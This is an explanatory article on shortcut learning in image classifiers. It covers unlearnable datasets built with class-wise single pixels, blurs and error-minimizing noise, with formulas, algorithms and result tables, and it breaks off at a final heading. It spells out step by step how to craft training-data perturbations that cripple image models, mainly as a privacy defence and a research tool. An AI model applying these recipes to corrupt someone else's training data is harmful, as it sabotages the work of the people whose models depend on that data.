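# Shortcut learning in deep networks: evidence from single-pixel and blur-based unlearnable data

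## Shortcuts, unlearnable data and the size of a perturbation

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to rely on a cue that happens to separate its training examples instead of the feature its designers intended. In image classification, where a neural network learns to assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, the cue may be a background, a texture or a mark left by the equipment. Researchers first described such cues in ordinary photographs, but some now create them by altering every training image according to its class. They then train a network on the altered images and measure how badly it does on normal ones. A training set altered for this purpose is called an unlearnable dataset.

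Two of these datasets are unusually simple. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets a single pixel to the same colour in every training image of a class, and CUDA (Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset, unrelated to Nvidia's software) applies a different blur to each class. One recoloured pixel is local but may be a very large change in brightness, and a blur covers the whole picture, so neither dataset fits well with the common description of networks as preferring "local, low-amplitude" patterns.

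### Rules that pass the test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In their best-known example, most training photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can learn to find cows by detecting grass and will then miss a cow on a beach. Another of their examples involves a much smaller cue. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

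Ordinary testing misses this because researchers usually make the test set by shuffling one collection of images and splitting it in two, so the test half has the same regularities as the training half, including the grass. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule, and testing on new images of the same kind can't show which rule a network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, their network did no better than chance, so it had been using location.

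They add that the design of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, prevents it from taking this shortcut. That seems hard to reconcile with One-Pixel Shortcut data, where the pixel's position is part of the cue.

Learning a cue is also distinct from failing to learn the object. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports measuring the two separately in networks trained on skewed and on clean data. Early layers contributed mostly to encoding the cue, and deep layers mostly to forgetting the object's real features.

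### The pictures and the networks

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 colour training photographs in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck, and a separate test set. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, making 3,072 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

The standard network is ResNet-18, the 18-layer version of a design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it classifies about 94 or 95% of the test images correctly. The design has "shortcut connections", which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and are unrelated to shortcut learning.

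ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which means it slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. For example, a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a sharp edge between a dark area and a bright one. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels outputs 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 at the four inner positions, which blurs the edge into a ramp. A filter that subtracts the left neighbour from the right one outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, which marks the edge and is zero in the flat areas. ResNet-18 learns its filters, most of them 3 by 3, during training.

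Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has the highest frequency that pixels can represent. The averaging filter turns its inner values into 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, so the swing between dark and bright shrinks from 1 to 1/3. A smooth wave that repeats every sixteen pixels keeps about 95% of its swing under the same filter. Any image is a sum of such waves, and away from the borders a convolution rescales and shifts each wave separately. A blur can therefore leave a class-specific trace in the balance of frequencies even when no single spot looks altered.

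A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, rather than relying on small sliding filters. Experimenters can therefore use it to check whether an effect depends on those filters. Wu and colleagues included compact vision transformers in their tests.

Data augmentation randomly crops, stretches or recolours the training images on each pass through the data. This usually improves accuracy on new images, but it may also disturb an added cue.

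### Three measures of size

The perturbation is the difference between an altered image and its original. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Three norms measure its size. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

Turning one pixel of a black image white changes three values from 0 to 1. Another kind of perturbation moves every value in an image up or down by 8/255, about 0.031. Researchers commonly treat changes up to this limit as invisible to people.

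| Norm | One white pixel on black | Noise of 8/255 in every value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3 | 3,072 |
| ℓ2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | ≈ 0.031 |

The single-pixel perturbation is about a thousand times smaller than the noise in ℓ0, practically the same size in ℓ2, and 32 times larger in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 match is a coincidence of image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, the noise would have an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2, while the pixel's would still be 1.73. "Low-amplitude" therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

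The choice of norm also decides what a defence covers. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually very slightly, so that a trained network gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the defence, adversarial training, as a problem with two opposed parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

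Here x is an image, y its label, δ the perturbation, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that is high when the prediction is poor. The inner step searches the allowed set S for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Mądry and colleagues took S to be an ℓ∞ ball, so no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 8/255, the white-pixel perturbation is far outside S.

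### Training data with the lesson removed

The makers of an unlearnable dataset want a model that fits the altered images perfectly and fails on clean ones. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem with one problem nested inside another. In the notation of Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, where F is the network:

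$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(F(x;\theta(\delta)), y) \right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta), y_i)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on the altered images, which yields weights θ(δ) that depend on the perturbations. The left-hand part is the loss of that trained model on clean images. The task is to choose perturbations within the size limit that make this loss as large as possible. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that altering the training set puts the clean test images outside the training distribution. This connects the construction to the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, with the clean test set corresponding to the beach images in their example.

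Nobody can solve the problem directly for a deep network, because improving the perturbations by a single step would require tracing the effect of a small change through the whole training run. Feng and colleagues approximated the solution with a second network that generated the noise. They trained a stand-in classifier, recorded its weights during training, and replayed the steps to see how different noise would have changed the loss on clean data. Training on the perturbed images reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 77.28% to 28.77%. When given the noise alone, the trained classifiers still predicted the correct label for roughly 73 to 95% of examples on the three datasets tested, which is fairly direct evidence that they had learned to predict labels from the noise.

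Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, substituted an easier problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \min_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), y) \right], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

They trained a ResNet-18 (f in the formula) for a few steps on the perturbed images, then froze its weights and adjusted the noise to lower the loss, clipping any noise that exceeded the limit. They repeated the two stages until the network made almost no errors. The resulting error-minimizing noise is either sample-wise, computed for each image, or class-wise, with one pattern for all images of a class.

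The inner problem is a minimisation, whereas in adversarial training it is a maximisation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Priors Backfire* that although Huang and colleagues call their method bi-level, it amounts to two alternating minimisations. Neither includes the loss on clean images, which the first formula was meant to raise, so experiments have to confirm that the network fails on them. Huang and colleagues expect it to fail because a network learns by correcting errors, and an image whose loss is already near zero gives it nothing to correct. For class-wise noise they offer a second explanation, closer to shortcut learning, which is that the pattern correlates with the label and the network learns the correlation.

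The experiments confirmed it. ResNet-18 fell from 94.77% clean test accuracy to 19.93% with sample-wise noise, and from 94.95% to 16.42% with class-wise noise. The effect depended on whether the noise carried information about the class, not just on its size. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise under the same 8/255 limit, accuracy dropped only from 94.56% to 90.52%. Under that limit, Huang and colleagues found that random noise did prevent useful learning when every image of a class received the same pattern, but the damage began only after about fifteen passes through the data, so stopping training earlier could avoid it.

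A network can score poorly on clean images without having learned a simple cue. Fowl and colleagues did the opposite of Huang and colleagues and chose noise that raised the loss of an already trained network. Huang and colleagues had found such noise ineffective when computed image by image, but Fowl and colleagues' stronger version reduced accuracy to 6.25%, below chance. They then gave each altered image the label that the network used to craft the noise had wrongly assigned to it, and models trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as models trained on clean data. The noise evidently contained useful features of the wrong class. Learning those features is a different failure from relying on a meaningless mark, but both can produce the same low accuracy.

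Huang and colleagues wanted to protect the privacy of people whose photographs companies collect from the internet to train commercial models. These people could add the noise to a picture before posting it. In a face-recognition trial, the researchers added the noise to the images of 50 people in a training set that also contained clean images of more than 10,000 others. The trained model recognised clean photographs of the 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

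The protection has clear limits. With noise on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, ResNet-18 still reached about 87%, since the clean 20% alone was enough to reach 84.30%. Adversarial training restored accuracy to about 79%. Pretraining on other images also weakens the protection. When Li and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it reached 61.82% on CIFAR-10 data with error-minimizing noise, against 84.10% on clean data. On CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, there was almost no gap (55.53% against 55.73%). Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in the review *SoK*, define unlearnability as a ceiling on clean performance that should hold with high probability. The protector aims to enforce this ceiling across all training procedures, which existing methods are still some way from doing.

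One-Pixel Shortcut and CUDA construct the cue directly, without optimising over a network's loss. This makes them useful for studying which features networks tend to rely on, because the experimenter knows exactly what the cue is. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as "structured shortcuts" and lists no evidence of deployment for either.

### One pixel after training, one pixel before it

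One-Pixel Shortcut is easy to confuse with a better-known single-pixel attack. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) attacked networks already trained on normal images. For each test image, they searched for a pixel and a new colour for it that would change the network's prediction. The search started from 400 random candidates, each a position and a colour, and repeatedly recombined them, keeping the better ones. It needed only the network's class probabilities. They changed only one pixel per image but did not limit how much its colour could change.

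On original CIFAR-10 test images, the attack succeeded against three networks in 22.60 to 35.20% of cases. The more widely quoted figures, 63.53 to 72.85%, come from a version of the test set distributed by the competition site Kaggle, in which many images had been rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. The Kaggle trials also included images that the networks already misclassified, which the trials on the original set left out.

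In the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, a normally trained network misclassifies a test image because one pixel has been changed. The pixel differs from image to image, and restoring its original value restores the correct prediction. When one pixel is changed in the training data instead, the change is the same for every image in a class. The network learns to rely on that pixel and then fails on unaltered test images. Su and colleagues showed that some images lie close to a class boundary along the direction of a single pixel, which is little evidence of what a network learns when a pixel and a bird both predict the label.

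## Training on images marked with a single pixel

Malhotra and Bowers (2019) set up this choice between an object and a pixel in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*. They are psychologists who were studying vision rather than data protection, and they wanted to know whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape, as people do. A network could learn to rely on shape if shape is the best cue in its training images, or its layered design could favour shape from the start. To tell these possibilities apart, they needed images in which shape and something unrelated to shape both predicted the label.

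### A pixel against a shape

They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels and recoloured one pixel in each, using a randomly chosen position and colour for each class. *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2020) loosened this rule. It drew the pixel's position and its red, green and blue values separately for each image from normal distributions with class-specific means, so the pixel indicated the class only roughly. Both studies used VGG-16, an older 16-layer convolutional network, and a 101-layer ResNet. The main results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

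The test images came in three versions. Some had the pixel of their own class, some had the pixel of another class, and some had none.

| Test images | Pixel fixed for the class | Pixel varying around a class average |
|---|---|---|
| Own class's pixel | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Another class's pixel | Zero | At or below chance |
| No pixel | Chance | Near chance, somewhat better for ResNet-101 |

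The zero accuracy is the most informative result, because a network that guessed at random when the pixel was misplaced would still be right about one time in ten. To score zero, the network has to follow the pixel every time, for example by classifying a plane as a deer when the image has the deer pixel.

Malhotra and colleagues regard the enlarged images as the harder test, since the network has to find one pixel among 50,176 instead of 1,024. But enlarging a picture sevenfold leaves it smooth, with no natural detail as fine as a single pixel, so the added pixel may be easier to detect. The disagreement matters little, because a VGG-16 trained from scratch on 32 by 32 images gave a very similar pattern of results.

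Networks came to rely on the pixel even when they were first trained on images without it, which gave them a reason to learn about shape. Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images until it classified nearly 90% correctly, then continued training on the same images with the pixel added. Afterwards it scored 0% on images with the wrong pixel and close to chance on images without one. Wu and colleagues report the same outcome for a ResNet-18 first trained on clean CIFAR-10. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't help either, although Li and colleagues found that it made error-minimizing noise much less effective. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, however.

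In another experiment, only three of the ten classes were marked. VGG-16 reached nearly 90% accuracy on the seven unmarked classes, so it must have learned useful features of the objects. It didn't use such features for the other three classes. Its accuracy on those was nearly 100% with the pixel but below chance without it, presumably because it had learned that unmarked images belong to the other seven.

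A pixel that appears in every image is also a more reliable cue than most that arise by accident in data collection. When Malhotra and colleagues marked only 90% of the training images, accuracy on unmarked test images rose to around 70%, still short of the usual 90% or so. Accuracy hadn't fully recovered even when only 70% of the images had the pixel. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that normally helps a network generalise, made the problem worse.

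Marking the training images of one class can make a network misclassify images of another class that carry the same mark. In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) chose a random pixel and set its blue value to 0 in every training image of one CIFAR-10 class, changing one of each image's 3,072 values. They then made the same change to test images of a second class. Four of their six networks, including VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 adapted to small images, misclassified between 74.1% and 98.9% of these. The much deeper DenseNet-121 made fewer errors, but still about 24 times as many as on normal data. Only the standard ResNet-18 seemed unaffected, and it had also done poorly on unaltered images. The accuracy curves during training looked normal because the validation images had the same mark as the training images, so validation did not reveal the problem,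 as Geirhos and colleagues described for natural shortcuts.

### Fixing the first layer

Malhotra and colleagues suspected that the networks lacked a constraint found in biological vision. They replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 Gabor filters and kept them fixed during training. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its border. It responds to edges and bars of one orientation and width, much like certain cells in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The 64 filters combined eight orientations, four stripe positions and two degrees of elongation.

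A single bright pixel contains all spatial frequencies equally, but a Gabor filter passes only a band of them, so it removes most of the pixel's signal. The outline of a wing is long enough to line up with the filter's stripes, so it produces a strong response. When the stripes repeated at intervals of four or five pixels or more, the network performed about equally well with the right pixel, the wrong pixel or no pixel.

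With the Gabor filters, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 dropped from around 95% to around 70%. The single-pixel comparison is also flawed, because the experiments with the filters used greyscale images and those without them used colour. Removing the colour removes part of the cue even without the filters. But the same change of filters also worked against salt-and-pepper noise, a scatter of black and white pixels whose density depended on the class, and those images were grey in both cases. The filters therefore probably account for most of the benefit. They don't make a network prefer shape, though. Malhotra and colleagues expect that a network would still use any predictive cue broad enough to pass through them.

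### Choosing the pixel

Neither group looked for the best pixel. Wu and colleagues did, and their search is the core of One-Pixel Shortcut. It takes each class separately:

1. Go through all 32 × 32 positions in the image. At each one, try the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. That makes 8,192 candidates.
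2. For each candidate, measure how far the new colour is from the original pixel in every image of the class.
3. Divide the mean of these distances by their variance, and keep the candidate with the highest result.
4. Set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class.

In symbols, the score of position p and colour c for class k is

$$G_k(p,c) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in D_k} d(x)}{\operatorname{Var}_{x \in D_k} d(x)}, \qquad d(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} |x_j(p) - c_j|$$

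where D_k is the set of clean images of the class and j runs over the three colour channels. The distance d can be anything from 0, when the pixel already has the new colour, to 3, when all three channels go from one extreme to the other.

As an invented example, suppose the new colour is white and the class is ships. At one position, the original pixels are all fairly dark, with an average of 0.2 in each channel, so the mean distance to white is 2.4. They differ little from ship to ship, with a variance of 0.05, so the score is 2.4 / 0.05 = 48. At another position, the pixels are darker on average, with a mean distance of 2.7, but some of the photographs are bright there. This raises the variance to 0.30, so the score is 2.7 / 0.30 = 9. The first position scores higher, although the change there is smaller. The second would need a variance below about 0.056 to score higher than the first.

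Variance tends to determine which pixel the method chooses, since the mean can't exceed 3 but the variance can come close to zero. The chosen pixel is therefore not necessarily the one with the largest change. Zhang and colleagues write that the method finds the pixels causing the largest shift in the data and maximises their values, but one of the eight colours is black, which sets every value to its minimum. The change is still large. A mean distance of 2.4 corresponds to 0.8 per channel, about 25 times the usual limit of 8/255.

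The score is also a somewhat indirect measure of how well the pixel identifies a class. It compares the new colour with the original pixels of the same class, but a white pixel on every ship is informative because frogs and trucks don't have one in that place. A high score is a good sign that the pixel is informative only if the classes originally look broadly alike at that position. The published algorithm also has no step to prevent two classes from getting the same pixel and colour.

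The search is fast because it needs no neural network. It took about 30 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about half an hour for error-minimizing noise. Zhang and colleagues classify a perturbation as a shortcut if it is made without computing gradients through a model. The perturbations found by the search don't depend on a particular network, which should help them carry over to other architectures.

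Someone who wants to protect data may not have the whole dataset. Wu and colleagues therefore ran the search on 1% of the training images, about 50 per class, and applied the pixels it found to the whole training set. Clean test accuracy fell to 32.87%, about twice the 15.56% reached when the search used every image, but still far below normal. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 to the images outside the sample barely changed the result, to 32.10%.

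### Accuracy on unmarked images

Wu and colleagues trained six networks on the marked images and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. For comparison, they trained the same networks on clean images and on images with error-minimizing noise that a ResNet-18 had generated.

| Network | Clean training data | Error-minimizing noise | One-Pixel Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.27% | 26.98% | 22.19% |
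| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 23.72% | 11.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 23.96% | 12.76% |
| Compact vision transformer (CVT-7-4) | 87.46% | 27.60% | 18.21% |
| Compact convolutional transformer (CCT-7-3×1) | 88.98% | 27.06% | 17.95% |

The pixel did more damage than the noise on every network. The noise worked best on ResNet-18, the network used to generate it, and was somewhat less effective on the others. The pixel was not generated using any particular network, and DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-28-10, two of the strongest networks on clean data, performed worst when trained with it. The two transformers did slightly better than ResNet-18, but the difference is hardly large enough to suggest that the effect depends on convolutional filters. All six networks reached very high accuracy on the marked training images within a few passes, much sooner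 than on clean data.

Wu and colleagues obtained these numbers with random crops and flips, their default augmentation. Stronger augmentation restores much of the accuracy, but adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 does not. Crops and flips move the pixel, so the network saw it in a range of positions. This may explain why a pixel with a random position and colour left their ResNet-18 with around 50% accuracy, whereas Malhotra and Bowers, whose methods list no cropping or flipping, reduced their network's accuracy to chance without any search.

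The effect also appeared in larger photographs. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68% and DenseNet-121's from 75.14% to 11.48%. Chance is 1% with 100 classes, so ResNet-18 was still right almost ten times as often as a guesser and must have learned something about the objects. The ImageNet results therefore don't quite support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the networks capture only the pixel and no semantic information. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of 15.56% was also above the 10% expected from guessing, though not by much.

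### Moving the pixel to another picture

Wu and colleagues shuffled the perturbations to find out what the networks had learned instead of the objects. They added the perturbation δ from one training image to a different image and used the label of the image the perturbation came from, so a picture of a frog with a ship's perturbation was labeled as a ship. A network that classifies by the picture should then be right about 10% of the time, when the two images happen to be of the same class, while one that classifies by the perturbation should be right nearly always.

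The test used three ResNet-18 networks, one trained on clean images, one on images with error-minimizing noise and one on images with the pixel. The percentages are for training images.

| Images shown | Trained on clean images | Trained with the noise | Trained with the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.96 | 25.16 | 15.48 |
| With noise | 94.00 | 99.99 | 15.54 |
| With noise from another image | 9.97 | 48.97 | 10.15 |
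| With pixel | 99.52 | 25.07 | 99.97 |
| With pixel change from another image | 9.82 | 10.35 | 72.43 |

The network trained on clean images almost ignored the pixel, as expected of a network that relies on the objects. It scored 99.52% when the picture and the pixel agreed and at chance when they disagreed. The network trained with the pixel followed the transplanted change 72.43% of the time, even though the picture showed the wrong object. For the noise, the figure was 48.97%. A network trained on one kind of perturbation failed on shuffled perturbations of the other kind, so it had learned a specific cue rather than a general sensitivity to tampering.

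The 72.43% figure probably understates how much the network relied on the pixel. Because a perturbation is a difference, it only reliably produces the target colour on the image it came from. If the target is white and the original pixel is 0.7 in each channel, the perturbation is +0.3. Adding that to a pixel of 0.2 in another image gives 0.5, a mid-grey. The search favours positions where the original pixels are similar, which should keep most of these errors small, but some of the transplanted pixels must have been far from the target colour. Error-minimizing noise has no target colour, so it doesn't have this problem, and the gap between the two methods may be wider than it looks. When Malhotra and colleagues swapped pixels between classes, they avoided the problem by setting the new colour directly, and their networks almost always predicted the class that the pixel indicated.

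### Position in a convolutional network

ResNet-18 must use the pixel's position as well as its colour. One-Pixel Shortcut has only eight colours for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so at least two classes share a colour. With equally large classes, a rule based on colour alone could classify at most 80% of the images correctly, but ResNet-18 reached 99.97%. It could in principle separate classes with the same colour by recognising the objects, but its 15.48% accuracy on unaltered images suggests it did little of this. Consistent with the use of position, accuracy on unaltered images barely fell when the training pixel kept its class's colour but moved from image to image.

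Yet a convolutional network should not be able to use the place. It applies the same filters everywhere, so if an object moves three pixels to the right, the output of each filter moves three pixels to the right too. ResNet-18 then averages each filter's output over the whole picture before it makes its decision, and an average doesn't depend on where the values are. This reasoning lies behind the remark by Geirhos and colleagues that a convolutional design rules out shortcuts based on location. (VGG-16 is an easier case. It ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position.)

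The average of a filter's output over all positions can depend on where a bright pixel is, because real images have edges. Without edges, the average would be the same wherever the pixel was. At the border, a 3 by 3 filter reaches past the last pixel, and most networks fill the missing values with zeros, which is called zero padding. For example, a filter that gives each position the value of its right-hand neighbour shifts a row of pixels one step to the left. Suppose the row has six pixels, all 0 except for one bright pixel with the value 1. If the bright pixel is at the right end, it moves to the fifth position, and the average of the output is 1/6. If it is at the left end, it is shifted out of the row, and the average is 0.

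A second layer of this kind also removes a pixel that started in the second position, and a third layer removes one from the third, so each additional layer carries the influence of the border further inward. No pixel in a CIFAR-10 image is more than 16 steps from an edge, and ResNet-18 shortens that distance by shrinking the image several times between layers.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) worked out this mechanism in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* by counting how many of a filter's weights are applied to each pixel. With zero padding, a 3 by 3 filter applies all nine weights to a pixel in the middle of the image but only four to a corner pixel. To test the mechanism, they placed identical patches at the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a network with one layer and a single 5 by 5 filter to tell the two positions apart, which it did perfectly.

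One experiment tested how far from the image border networks can still detect location. Each small photograph was placed in one of two opposite corners of a black square, and increasingly wide black margins were added around the square. ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart with a margin of 128 pixels, which is more than the distance from the centre of a standard 224-pixel image to its edge. BagNet-33, whose outputs each depend on an area of at most 33 by 33 pixels, failed far from the border, as expected if networks use the border to detect location. Networks with random, untrained filters succeeded only fairly close to the edge, so training increases the distance at which networks can detect location.

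Telling two corners apart is easier than telling ten pixel positions apart. In a finer task from *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) put a CIFAR-10 image in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a version of ResNet-18 to name the cell. The network was right 100% of the time, even with 49 cells, although its last step was an average over the whole picture. The position survives the averaging because different filters respond to different parts of the picture, so the list of averages has a different pattern for each cell. When the researchers shuffled that list, accuracy on the 49 cells fell to 21.4%. Accuracy at recognising the object in the image fell much less, from 82.1% to 69.9%.

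These networks were trained to report a location, but networks trained only to recognise objects also learn about position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained one small extra layer to predict how far to the right each point was. On natural images, the rank correlation between predicted and true positions was .742 using features from VGG-16, .933 using features from a 152-layer ResNet, and .012 using the raw image. Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 cut its correlation to .381, though this may partly reflect damage to the network, since its filters had been learned with the padding in place. Adding zero padding to the small layer itself avoids this problem, and it raised the correlation on raw images from .012 to .274.

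Networks can also get position information from padding that doesn't use zeros. In the grid task, location accuracy stayed at 100% when the network filled the border by mirroring or repeating the nearest pixels. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zero padding provides more position information than the other common types, and describes the border as an anchor from which this information spreads over the whole image.

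A change to a single pixel can persist through many layers of a network. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced such changes through networks trained on normal images. Even in a very deep ResNet, the change spread from one spot to the whole image and reached the last layer. In some layers, the resulting differences were almost as large as the largest values the unchanged image had produced. When a network trains on marked images, strengthening such a signal would help reduce its training loss.

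None of these studies of position used One-Pixel Shortcut data, so applying their findings to it is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A direct test would be to train a ResNet-18 with circular padding, which fills the border with pixels from the opposite side of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert calculate that all of a filter's weights are then applied to every position. If the network relies on the border to locate the pixel, it should start to confuse classes marked with the same colour.

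## Training on images blurred differently for each class

A network that relies on a marked pixel needs some way to track its position, whereas a blur acts the same way across the whole image. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) gave each class of CIFAR-10 its own blur and trained ResNet-18 on the blurred images. ResNet-18 then classified 18.48% of clean test images correctly, close to the 15.56% that Wu and colleagues obtained with a single pixel.

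### Making the images

The construction has three steps:

1. For each class, make a 3 by 3 filter. Set one of its nine weights, chosen at random, to 1. Draw the other eight at random between 0 and a number called the blur parameter, which is 0.3 for CIFAR-10.
2. Convolve every training image of the class with this filter.
3. Divide each blurred image by its largest value, so that all its pixel values lie between 0 and 1 again.

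The eight random weights average 0.15, so together with the 1 they add up to about 2.2. A flat grey area with the value 0.5 becomes 1.1, which is why the third step is necessary. In the final image, about 45% of each pixel comes from a single original pixel and the rest from its neighbours. The picture looks softer but is still easy to recognise. Sadasivan and colleagues' conference slides show the 1 in the centre of the filter. Placing the 1 anywhere else also shifts the picture by one pixel, which makes little difference when a network is trained on random crops.

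Larger photographs need larger filters, so for ImageNet-100, the first 100 classes of ImageNet, Sadasivan and colleagues used 9 by 9 filters with a blur parameter of 0.06. The 80 random weights add up to 2.4 on average, and the original pixel contributes about 29% of the total weight.

Blurring the images, like searching for the best pixel, doesn't require a neural network, and it took 10.8 seconds for CIFAR-10. The changes have no fixed size limit, and a larger blur parameter makes them more visible. The value of 0.3 was a compromise between lowering accuracy on clean images and keeping the pictures natural-looking.

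### The trace in the frequencies

Blurring weakens fine detail more than coarse detail, and the filter determines by how much. The blur is a convolution, so it multiplies each frequency component of the image by a factor called the filter's response at that frequency.

The one-dimensional filter [a, 1, a] is simple enough to work out by hand. To each pixel, it adds a times the left neighbour and a times the right neighbour. Suppose a row of pixels is the wave cos(ωn), where n is the pixel's number and ω is how far the wave advances from one pixel to the next. A constant row has ω = 0, and a row that alternates at every pixel has ω = π. The filter's output is

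$$a\cos(\omega(n-1)) + \cos(\omega n) + a\cos(\omega(n+1)) = (1 + 2a\cos\omega)\cos(\omega n)$$

The output is the same wave with its height multiplied by 1 + 2a cos ω. This factor is 1 + 2a for a constant row and 1 − 2a for the fastest alternation. The following values are relative to the constant row:

| Wave repeats every | ω | Relative gain, a = 0.1 | Relative gain, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
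| (constant row) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 pixels | π/4 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 4 pixels | π/2 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 2 pixels | π | 0.67 | 0.11 |

If one class has a = 0.1 and another has a = 0.4, the finest detail relative to the coarsest is one-sixth as strong in the second class as in the first. The rescaling in the third step multiplies an image's whole spectrum by one number, so it leaves these ratios unchanged.

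A network receives only the blurred image, so it can infer the filter only if the original images have fairly similar spectra, as photographs do. The strength of the waves in a photograph falls roughly in inverse proportion to their frequency. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes this pattern as characteristic of most natural scenes. Strength is proportional to 1/f^s, where f is the frequency and the slope s is close to 1. *Image statistics substantiate Gaudí's naturalistic design principles* reports a slope of 1.01 ± 0.14 for photographs of natural scenes. Raising the slope by 0.14 weakens a wave that repeats every 2 pixels by a factor of about 1.3 relative to one that repeats every 16, whereas changing the filter parameter a from 0.1 to 0.4 weakens it by a factor of 5.9.

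A photograph's subject can still affect its detail in a way that resembles some blur. Contemporary buildings had a mean slope of 1.55, which corresponds to a factor of about 3 in the same comparison. The real filters also differ less in overall strength than the two in the example, because each has eight random weights that partly average out. A single ratio of fine to coarse detail would therefore distinguish ten classes poorly.

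But images have two dimensions, so blurs can also differ in direction. Suppose a filter has 1 in the centre, 0.3 to the left and right of it, and 0.05 everywhere else. Its relative gain is 0.16 for vertical stripes one pixel wide and 0.68 for horizontal ones. Rotating the filter by 90 degrees swaps these values. Both filters blur equally strongly, but a network can tell them apart by comparing fine detail in the two directions.

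ResNet-18 is well suited to comparing the amounts of fine vertical and horizontal detail in an image. Some of its learned filters can respond to one and some to the other, and the network then averages their responses over the whole image to measure how much of each is present. This averaging makes a single pixel harder to locate, but it discards no useful information about a blur.

Simpler filters reduce test accuracy less. In *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried filters that work only along rows or only along columns, with one parameter per class instead of the eight random weights. ResNet-18 reached a clean test accuracy of 39.65% and 40.36% with these filters, compared with 26.49% when trained on CUDA images.

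### A theorem about two Gaussian classes

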